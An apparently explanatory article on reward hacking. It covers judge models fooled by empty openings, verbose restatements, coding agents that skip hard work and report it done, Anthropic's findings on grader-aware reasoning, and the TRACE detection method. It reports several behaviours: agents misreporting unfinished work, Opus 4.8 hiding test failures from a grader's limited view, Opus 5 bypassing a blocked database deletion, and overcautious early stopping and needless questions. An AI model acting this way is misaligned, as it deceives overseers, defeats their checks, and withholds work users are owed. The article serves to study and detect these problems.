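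Routine referral also fails people who can't easily get an appointment and people who have already seen a doctor and want help understanding what they were told. If someone asks what a word in a lab report means, the model can explain it immediately. If it only suggests discussing the report with a doctor, the user goes without that explanation, yet an evaluator who checks for caution may find nothing wrong.

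A useful referral tells the user how soon to go, where to go, which symptoms would make it more urgent and what to do in the meantime. A stock referral would fit almost any question on the same subject. An evaluator can remove the referral from an answer and check whether the rest addresses the user's question. For a suspected heart attack, an excellent answer may contain little besides the referral, so physicians first have to decide which questions call for more than that.

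## Opening phrases and restated questions accepted as solutions

Medical rubrics allow evasion partly because most medical questions have no single reference answer. But a judge model can fail even when it has a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy learned to write "Thought process:" and stop. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct, even though it could compare each one with the right answer.

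### How the training run collapsed

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions drawn from the web, and it wrote four responses to each. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then received the question, one response and the reference answer. It was instructed to output YES if the response's final answer matched the reference, and NO otherwise. A YES earned 1 point and a NO earned 0. The training algorithm made the rewarded responses more probable, and the process repeated with new questions.

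Many ordinary solutions begin with a phrase like "Thought process:", so the policy probably already stopped after one sometimes, and each reward made it do so more often. The policy soon had little to gain from solving the problem. If the evaluator in the earlier hedging example accepted 90% of empty openings, a real attempt would score higher only if the policy had more than a 94% chance of being right.

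The researchers noticed the collapse because the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent it. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" alone and nearly all the rest with similar openings. The reward did not reveal the problem, because it came from the same judge that was accepting these responses.

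A second judge can provide that warning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar collapse with a judge the researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o score responses to 1,000 training questions and compared its scores with the training reward. This check only works if the second judge doesn't share the first one's flaw.

Such a collapse doesn't happen every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, describes an experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are at risk as well as judge models. One has led a policy to write a single empty sentence.

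### Why the reference answer did not protect the judge

Zhao and colleagues' standard instructions tell judges to answer NO if a solution is unclear or incomplete, so judges should reject a bare opening phrase. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges may solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response, which they had occasionally seen Claude 4 do. If so, the judge outputs YES whenever its own answer is right, regardless of what the policy wrote.

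One test of the idea removed the question from the judge's prompt, which left the judge nothing to solve. Another test had the judge reason first and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average acceptance rate for ten empty responses.

| Questions | Standard prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
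| High-school mathematics | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |

The mathematics results fit the explanation well. The judge accepted the most empty responses on the easiest problems, where its own answer would most often match the reference, and asking it to reason made this worse. But Llama 3 70B showed the opposite pattern, accepting 83% of empty responses on grade-school problems and 89% on olympiad-level ones, which it would rarely have solved. The explanation also doesn't account for the open-ended questions, where half of the empty responses still passed after the question was removed. Removing the question therefore works well for mathematics but poorly elsewhere, especially since a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded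 answers mean the same thing.

### False-positive rates across judges

A false positive is a wrong response that the judge accepts. The next table gives the average false-positive rate for the ten empty responses across all five question sets, and the highest rate for any one response on any one set. The last column shows how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

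| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus empty responses | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

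Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. A check on ordinary answers can't reveal this flaw, because it doesn't include responses that contain only a two-word opening phrase and a colon.

A judge's agreement with people is also a poor predictor of training results. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from errors that a policy can learn to trigger. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. In another, the evaluator accepted any response containing the word "python", and the policy's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, presumably because real attempts were already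 accepted more often than that. A judge may therefore not need to reject every empty response, as long as it accepts them less often than real attempts.

### Retraining the judge on empty responses

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the set's questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to the original data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the near-zero rates in the table's last row do not come from memorising them.

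But most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Training on those alone reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, although part of that drop may be due to a different prompt. The extra fragments mainly helped with the worst cases, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did little harm to ordinary judging. Agreement with people fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and accuracy on a hard public test of judges rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

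Blocking a known phrase with a fixed rule is much weaker. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their training runs after blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern in each, only 10 and 20 training steps later than before. They also tested two judges released in 2026, which accepted "Thought process:" on just 3.2% and 1.5% of problems. But the first, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted another empty response on 84.7% of problems, so a low acceptance rate for the well-known phrase doesn't mean that a judge is safe.

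### Repeating the question when unsure

Several of the published fragments do little more than restate the question. One says that solving the problem means finding the mode, median and average of some students' donations, which was the question.

Models also restate questions when no judge is rewarding them for it. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, counted this as *verbosity compensation*, which they defined as giving a response that could be shortened without losing information, even though the prompt asked for a concise one. The term also covers vague answers, lists of possible answers, and needless detail or formatting. One model, asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, replied "It is very large".

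The study tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose right answers were at most three words long. It counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose, a strict limit that also counts a correct answer in a short sentence as verbose. Average verbosity rates ranged from 14% for Llama 3 70B to more than half for two models from Mistral. GPT-4o's average was 29%, and the 50.4% in the paper's abstract comes from just one set, about books and film scripts.

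Verbose answers were usually worse. On questions about research papers, concise answers contained on average 63% of the words in the right answer and verbose ones 42%, even though longer answers have more chances to include them. Difficult questions probably cause both the extra words and the errors, so the comparison doesn't show that verbosity makes answers worse.

First-token probabilities suggest that models restate the question when no answer stands out, because repeating a word from it is a safe way to begin. When Llama 3 8B was confident, as with a question about the number of users in a survey, it gave 98% probability to the first digits of the right answer. When asked for the average length of some sentences (15.5 words), it gave 18% to "15" and 48% to "Average", a word from the question. It started with "Average", had to continue the phrase, and ended up with 16.5.

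Later work supports the link between length and error but suggests that length is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong answer came with 1.3 to 4.8 times as much generated text as the median right one, but the two groups overlapped substantially. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length separated right from wrong answers about equally well in models with and without reasoning training. But of the signals studied, length carried over least well between kinds of task, so a length threshold that works for mathematics may fail on other questions.

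Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested whether newer models had become more concise. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a very short reply and counted the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest overall excess. On unclear messages such as "it doesn't work", its median reply was 18 characters too long, while GPT-5.2's was 190. The count doesn't separate restatement from other kinds of padding.

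### When a restatement is useful

Repeating a question can improve the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, and its processing of each word can draw only on the words before it. If a question follows a long list, the question can't affect how the model processes the list. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the prompt twice. When the models answered without reasoning, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content.

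When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the request made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests. The researchers expected this, because models often repeat parts of the request at the start of their reasoning. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 3.09 points from a repeated question when told to answer directly, but only 0.67 with its default prompts.

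A restatement in the model's reasoning may therefore be useful, but more copying isn't necessarily better. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55% to 64% of long mathematics problems when less than 40% of its reasoning overlapped with the prompt. As the overlap rose above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and its reasoning became nearly three times as long. Again, the hardest problems may have caused both the extra copying and the lower accuracy.

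A restatement in the final answer is useful if it tells the user how the model understood an ambiguous request. If a user writes on a Wednesday, "Move the meeting to next Friday," a reply that names the date lets them catch a mistake before anyone receives the invitation, while one that only repeats the request leaves the date ambiguous. If the request is too unclear to act on, a short question is even better, and Borisov and colleagues treat one as the ideal reply.

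### Removing the restatement to see what is left

An evaluator can tell a useful restatement from an evasive one by deleting everything the question already said and reading the rest. If a manager asks why sales fell in March, for example, the evaluator would delete any statement that sales fell in March and check whether the remaining text gives a reason.

| Reply | What is left |
|---|---|
| "You want to know why sales fell in March. Several factors contributed to the decline." | Nothing |
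| "Sales fell in March because the Leeds shop was closed for two weeks." | The Leeds shop was closed for two weeks |
| "If you mean revenue, it fell because of the spring discount. The number of items sold went up." | A cause, and a distinction the manager hadn't made |

The second sentence of the first reply only restates the question's assumption that something caused sales to fall, although it looks like the start of an explanation. A program that only looked for repeated words would miss this restatement. Pham and colleagues' reward for answers based on retrieved passages comes closer to catching it, because it gives no credit for a sentence that the question alone supports.

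The test shows whether a reply contains an answer, but not whether the answer is right. In the 2024 study, a model asked which of two plant genera had more species replied "Pistacia has more species". Removing the words restated from the question leaves "Pistacia", which is an answer, but an incorrect one.

Developers can also test a judge before training by giving it only the deleted part. If the judge accepts this restatement, a policy that often begins its answers with one already produces the exploit and only has to learn to stop there.

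## Coding agents that stop early and report the work as done

Shortcuts are harder to spot in a coding agent's work than in a two-sentence reply that restates the question. The agent may work for hours and change dozens of files, and someone who reads only its summary can't tell whether part of the work is missing. In 2026, users still found that some of the best agents skipped the harder parts of long tasks and reported the whole job as finished.

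### Placeholder comments in 2023

Programmers were already calling models lazy in 2023, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. When editing a long file, it sometimes wrote a comment such as "…include original method body…" instead of the code.

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* measured this habit. Aider is a tool that lets a language model edit a programmer's files, and its developer built 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. In each task, the model had to turn a method (a function that belongs to a class) into a separate function outside the class, which required almost no rewriting. A program then checked that the file was still valid Python, that the new function was about as large as the old method, and that the class had shrunk by about the same amount. A function with a placeholder comment instead of its code would be too small to pass.

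In Aider's original format, the model quoted the block of code to change and then wrote a replacement. In the new format, it wrote a unified diff, the standard list of removed and added lines that programming tools use to apply a change.

| Measure | Original format | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, tasks with placeholder comments | 12 of 89 | 4 of 89 |
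| GPT-4 from June 2023, tasks passed | 26% | 59% |

Nobody retrained the models, so the change of format alone made the same policy write fewer placeholders. Aider's explanation is that diffs are usually read by programs, which can't act on an informal note about restoring the old code, while people can and often leave each other such notes. GPT-4 Turbo may therefore have picked up the habit from ordinary text, without any reward for saving effort. Adding a plea to the prompt, which said that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000, lowered scores in both formats.

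However, the rise in the score overstates the drop in laziness. GPT-4 Turbo passed about 36 more tasks but left placeholders in only eight fewer. Most of the improvement probably came from edits that Aider could apply without errors, which depends on skill and formatting.

### Parts left out of long tasks

Agents can now take on whole projects, so they can leave out much more work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult research and engineering tasks. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left something out and then said it had finished. Its reports listed completed work at length, sometimes with check marks, and either omitted the gaps or mentioned them where a reader would easily miss them. It usually left out the harder parts,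 especially those whose results a program couldn't easily check.

In one case, Greenblatt wanted to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one task can pause while others run, and to allow interruptions at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that included the conversion and testing. It added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It implemented none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. It described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of that, again without mentioning the rest.

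Some of the omissions were much simpler. One agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors. Another agent built a dataset of questions that were each meant to require two or more steps, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When Greenblatt asked to see some examples, the agent displayed them neatly and didn't mention the flaw. When he asked if there were any issues, it identified the problem immediately.

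The agents often stopped early when they had used much of their context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and often stopped just before filling it. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, but he thinks this was mostly because of the larger window.

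### Checklists, reviewers and invented deadlines

Greenblatt first told the agent to work thoroughly and resist its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored this instruction. A checklist to complete before finishing helped somewhat, and so did making the agent start a second copy of the model to review the work. But when the reviewer said that something was missing, the agent excused it as future work or a documented limitation, or said that it had run out of time, although there was no deadline. When he gave the agent a budget, it also used the budget as a reason to stop.

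He then added a program that kept the agent running until it wrote a specific sentence saying, roughly, that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

Anthropic found a more elaborate evasion in Claude Opus 4.8 while monitoring its internal use of the model. A grader model kept sending Opus 4.8 messages to continue working because it detected signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced these messages and reasoned that the failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. The grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the session, so Opus 4.8 planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough passing output to push the earlier failures out of view. It then carried out the plan. Anthropic describes attempts to get past graders as very rare.

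In Greenblatt's experience, an agent's account of its own work often misled the reviewer, a judge model. Reviewers assessed simple projects reasonably well, but on harder ones they sometimes accepted false claims of success, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less, a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. When agents wrote the reviewer's instructions, they sometimes asked for a less critical review.

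A very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6's results worse overall, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, it often skipped parts of the task for no good reason. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist, a separate review of what the agent had and hadn't done, and a new agent with an empty context window to do whatever was missing. This mostly worked, but it was slower and produced bloated results. Where the problems were worst, he estimates that measures designed for the specific case solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

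### Why a grader might reward silence

Greenblatt tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning on hard-to-grade tasks rewarded agents for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not reporting that they had skipped them. We can see how this could happen by imagining a task with one hard part and comparing a grader who reads only the report with one who checks every requirement.

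| What the agent does with the hard part | Accepted by the grader who reads the report | Accepted by the grader who checks every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Completes it | 95% | 95% |
| Tries and visibly fails | 20% | 20% |
| Skips it and says so | 30% | 30% |
| Skips it silently | 70% | 10% |

With the first grader, trying beats skipping silently only if the agent's chance of success exceeds (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 67%. Skipping the part and saying so is never the best choice, since saying nothing always scores higher. With the second grader, skipping silently is the worst choice. The agent does best by trying if its chance of success is above about 13%, and by admitting the omission if it is lower. Checking for missing parts therefore encourages more effort and more honesty, even if the score for an honest admission stays the same.

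How developers handle long outputs in training could also encourage early stopping. Greenblatt suggests that a length penalty may have rewarded finishing sooner, or that agents failed training tasks when they ran past the end of the context window. An agent trained this way might learn to finish while it still has room, which would fit Opus 4.5 stopping just before it ran out of context.

He calls the general tendency *apparent-success-seeking*. He suspects it is a collection of habits that scored well in training, and does not think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work. If he is right, the tendency is a minimal-effort strategy rather than sandbagging.

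The evidence comes mostly from one person's experience, along with what other users told him. His tasks were unusually likely to produce the behaviour because they were difficult, hard to check and often left to run for a long time without supervision. He expects much less of it in ordinary software work with a person closely involved. His tasks changed about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the two models hard to compare. Some people told him OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks. He could not always tell a bad incentive from an honest mistake, and he says parts of his account are guesses.

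Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for the models he used. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

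### Four tests of diligence

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published a month later, describes tests of several of these behaviours.

In the first test, the model has to report a statistic from a small dataset with a few flawed entries. In some versions the existing code handles these badly, for example by counting a broken measurement as zero. The model should notice this and correct it before reporting the number. The most common failure was to notice the problem and report the number anyway, and Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this.

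The second gives the model a coding session that did not fully succeed. Some tests may be failing, a requested feature may be missing, or the agent may have made a design decision without approval. The user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job. The user doesn't ask whether anything went wrong, so the model has to raise the problems itself.

In the third, the model answers questions about misleading code. For example, a function might silently cap one of its inputs, so the obvious answer is wrong and the model has to trace the value through several files.

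In the fourth, the model is asked for the exact command for a tool that was not in its training data. In one version, the model can't look it up and should say it doesn't know. In the other, a teammate has supplied a slightly wrong example, which the model should check before relying on it.

The table compares Opus 4.8 with earlier models and with two that Anthropic released afterwards, Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July.

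| Test | Opus 4.8 | Earlier model | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | No false numbers | Opus 4.5 especially prone to failure | Noticed every flaw, but fixed fewer | Noticed every flaw |
| Summaries that omitted important failures | 3.7% | 27.6% (Mythos Preview) | Slightly worse than Opus 4.8 | No result listed |
| Wrong answers about misleading code | 0% | 25% (Opus 4.7) | One wrong answer | Different test, no errors |
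| Unfamiliar command | Nearly perfect | Opus 4.7 more than ten times worse | Perfect without tools, worse at checking the example | Nearly perfect at checking the example |

Anthropic calls the drop in how often summaries omitted important failures five-fold, but the two percentages imply a more than seven-fold drop from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8.

Models with perfect scores can still handle a flaw differently. In one dataset, two of the 42 people had no recorded age, and the existing code counted their ages as zero, which lowered the average from 37.0 to 35.24. Opus 4.8 left these people out, explained that this went slightly beyond the request, and told the user how to undo the change. Mythos 5 said that the zeros lowered the results, but it called them a convention of the existing code, kept them, and offered to change them if asked. A user in a hurry would therefore end up with the wrong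 average. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was generally less explicit about such defects and more likely to present them as deliberate choices.

Anthropic describes the four tests as relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are also short, while the failures are most likely in long sessions. The summary test uses failed work from other models' training runs, and the user asks only for a summary so that the model won't continue the task. The test therefore shows whether a model reports a gap it finds in the record, but not whether it would have left the gap itself or been equally open about something it had just decided to skip.

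### Complaints from users and needless questions

People who tried these models before release were less impressed than the test results would suggest. They reported that Opus 4.8 hesitated and stopped early too often. It often paused to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes told users to go to bed. Users of Mythos 5 complained of laziness and "context anxiety", including cases where it stopped complex work for unclear reasons. Outside users of Opus 5 said it sometimes investigated too little or didn't fully complete their instructions. Anthropic's staff had almost the opposite complaint, that it kept checking answers it had already verified.

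These reports are informal, and Anthropic notes that they don't always match its measurements. But other evidence supports some of them. Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. In its review, Mythos Preview described a prominent pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented stopping as a principled limitation. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

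An agent that asks an unnecessary question defers part of its work to the user. Whether a question is necessary depends on how long the answer takes and how much rework it could prevent. If an answer takes ten minutes and a wrong guess means an hour of rework, asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing wrong exceeds 10/60, or about 17%. If the user won't reply for eight hours, the agent should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer, and it may be better off guessing and flagging the guess.

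An evaluator that scores one reply at a time would miss most of these drawbacks. A sensible question contains no errors to penalize, so it could score well for the same reason a hedge does. This is only a possible explanation, because Anthropic does not say what caused the needless questions.

Sometimes an agent clearly should ask the user before acting. In one session, Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database and was blocked. It considered handing the operation back to the user, but instead used a workaround without permission. Training an agent simply to ask fewer questions could make such mistakes more common.

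Hesitant agents can also score well on tests meant to measure care. For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the questions about misleading code with scenarios in which a computing job is failing, the evidence is confusing, and a careless agent might take a healthy machine out of service. The right decision in every scenario is to leave the machine alone, so an agent that is reluctant to do anything gets a good score. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because of this reluctance rather than more thorough investigation. Adding scenarios in which the machine is broken would distinguish reluctant agents from careful ones.

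### Reasoning about what a grader will check

If models report unfinished work as done because training rewarded apparent success, they might show signs of thinking about the grader. Anthropic found such signs when it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

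In one case, the user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of pointing this out, the model reasoned about whether the grader's clock was set to an earlier date, although nobody had mentioned a grader. The clearest examples came from early in training, and Anthropic did not see similar explicit reasoning in the finished model. Anthropic still calls the trend concerning because it may mean that the model prioritizes appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

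Some of this reasoning may not appear in the model's text. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, they suggested that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic doesn't trust it to give precise rates.

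An expense audit by an early version of Opus 5 shows how this might lead to a missing disclosure. One receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At that point, the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity included the phrase "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

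Anthropic tested whether thoughts about a grader affect behaviour in a version of Mythos 5, using coding tasks whose graders looked easy to exploit. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with being graded and suppressed them while the model worked. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct or announced that it had followed the instructions. Its reward on these tasks also fell.

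This is better evidence for the incentive than the transcripts are, because the researchers intervened instead of only observing. It shows that the graders rewarded some ways of presenting the work and that the model's representation of a grader helped to produce them. However, the interventions mostly affected presentation. The overall content of the solutions seemed to change little, though the researchers didn't measure it, and they didn't test whether the model skipped less work. They also found much less awareness of a grader in real use within the company than in the training tasks where it was common.

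So far, more reasoning about graders has not come with worse behaviour in Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.8 misled users less than earlier models did, including about whether it had succeeded. But Mythos Preview pointed out in its review that none of the tests checked specifically for gaming of the training process, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal.

### Asking the agent whether it finished

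The easiest way to check whether an agent has finished is to ask it. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. An agent whose training favours leaving problems out of a report may still answer a direct question truthfully, since a grader could easily reward omissions without rewarding lies.

An experiment on leaked answers supports this. Anthropic gave several Claude models problems to solve on its internal systems, where they could come across answers they were not supposed to use. When asked afterwards, the models admitted in the vast majority of cases that they had seen an answer, but they were less reliable at volunteering it. Even when the prompt told Mythos 5 to report any leak, it failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one. All the models were less likely to mention using leaked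 information if the prompt described this as cheating, so a neutral question may work better than an accusing one.

A direct question can suggest its own answer. Greenblatt noticed that models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one. Once, the model repeatedly asked him which issue he had in mind, when he had none. To find out how reliable an admission is, someone would have to ask the same question about finished work.

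Suppose an agent leaves 30 of 100 tasks unfinished and admits it in 27 of those cases. If it also says that 7 of the 70 finished tasks are incomplete, 27 of its 34 admissions are correct, or 79%. If it says this about 35 of the finished tasks, only 27 of 62 are correct, or 44%. Greenblatt does not give these rates. A user can partly avoid the problem by asking for evidence, such as the test that covers each requirement, instead of a yes or no. In the asynchronous conversion, asking which functions the program called would have exposed the gap without suggesting that there was one.

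An agent's response also seems to depend on who questions its work. Greenblatt's agent responded readily when a human hinted that something might be missing, but made excuses when an automated reviewer said it was. If a developer rewarded agents for saying they had finished, training would reinforce that claim whether or not it was true.

### Bad incentives or limited ability?

When earlier models failed to mention an important problem, Anthropic could usually assume that they had missed it. That explanation becomes less likely as models get better at spotting problems, so Anthropic now treats some of the same failures as alignment failures. It acknowledges that there is no sharp line between ignoring a mistake and missing it.

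Several observations suggest that incentives explain this behavior. The parts that Greenblatt's agents skipped were typically hard to check, so a grader could easily overlook the omission. In the flawed-data test, models often noticed the problem and reported the number anyway. When asked, Greenblatt's agent also said it had been looking for an excuse to stop, but this is weak evidence. Greenblatt doubts that Opus 4.5 can observe its own motives well enough for its explanation to be much more informative than another model's reading of the transcript.

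Other observations point to limited ability. A weak agent would fail at the hard parts anyway, and long sessions make it harder for a model to keep track of what remains. Both would produce the pattern that Greenblatt saw. The models may also be mistaken about their situation. In one session, someone told Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively and take its time. It made a single search, said there were no relevant papers and stopped. Anthropic's tool described internal activity about running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. In a long session on making a program faster, the tool's descriptions mentioned tiredness and a growing risk of errors at the points where the model decided to wind down, but the model's own text mentioned neither.

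Even a mistaken belief of this kind could come from training. If long sessions in training often ended in failure, associating length with danger would have helped the model there, and it might carry that association over to sessions with plenty of room. The descriptions can't settle this, because they come from a tool whose output sometimes contains made-up details, and they don't show where an association came from.

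Assigning a skipped part to a new agent can help separate the explanations. If the new agent can do it, the part was not too hard. Greenblatt's final method relied on this, and it often helped. But a new agent also starts with an empty context window, so its success doesn't show whether the first agent had a bad incentive or was struggling with a long session. A better test would give the part to the original agent in the same session, with a direct instruction and a program that checks the result. If the agent then succeeds, the long session was not what stopped it. Tests that cut a model's reasoning short can reveal some shortcuts in how it reached an answer, but skipped parts can be found by examining the work itself.

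The argument that incentives are the cause is stronger for the misleading reports than for the missing work. A model may be unable to finish the hard part of a long project, but reporting a known gap takes one sentence, which these models can usually write when asked. It should therefore be easier to train a model to disclose a gap than to fill it.

The later results fit this. Opus 4.8 became much more open about failures in the summary test, and Anthropic measured a substantial further improvement in Opus 5's disclosure of bad or lazy behaviour. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed completion less often than earlier models. Users of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 still complained of unfinished work. Greenblatt had expected roughly the reverse, as he was more confident of progress on early stopping than on overselling. But the improvements in disclosure come from Anthropic's own, mostly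 simulated tests, while the complaints about stopping come from real use, so the difference may come partly from how people looked for each problem.

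## Detecting shortcuts by cutting the reasoning short

A shortcut in a mathematics answer can be harder to find than a feature missing from a program, because a model can take the answer from a hint and then write plausible working that leads to it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (October 2025) proposed a way to detect such shortcuts without reading the working. They interrupt the model partway through its chain of thought and check whether it can already give an answer that the evaluator accepts.

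### How TRACE works

The method is called TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC is the area under a curve. The tester takes a finished response and cuts its chain of thought short at several points. At each cut, the tester inserts the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer at once. The evaluator from training then scores the answer. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and averaged their rewards. For code, they took one program and used the share of tests it passed as the score.

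The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep. With cuts at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and average rewards R₀ to R₄, joining the points with straight lines gives

score = 0.25 × (R₀/2 + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄/2).

Here are two invented examples.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
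| Works through the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Uses a shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

Both models earn a training reward of 0.9 with their full reasoning, so the reward doesn't show that the second model hardly needed its reasoning.

The researchers treat a score as suspicious if it is higher than the policy's average score before reinforcement learning. This initial policy succeeds mostly on easy problems, so a trained policy that needs even less of its reasoning on harder ones is probably using a shortcut. This assumes that the initial policy doesn't already exploit the loophole. If it does, the threshold is too high and the test misses some hacks.

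### Four planted loopholes

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model, on tasks with loopholes that they had added themselves.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer, disguised as a problem number | Accepts any negative number |
| Code | A correct solution, with an instruction not to use it | Accepts any program containing the word "else" |

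Changing the loophole made it possible to identify the hacks. A response counted as a hack if it succeeded with the right hint but failed with a wrong one, or if it passed only the faulty evaluator.

The researchers compared TRACE with monitors, which are models that read the whole chain of thought and look for signs of cheating. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of hacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. TRACE's F1 was over 65% higher than that of a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics, and over 30% higher than that of a 32-billion-parameter monitor in coding. In a second test, the detectors had to pick out the hacks among a single model's responses. TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In coding, TRACE scored only 0.6, but the monitor stayed below 0.1.

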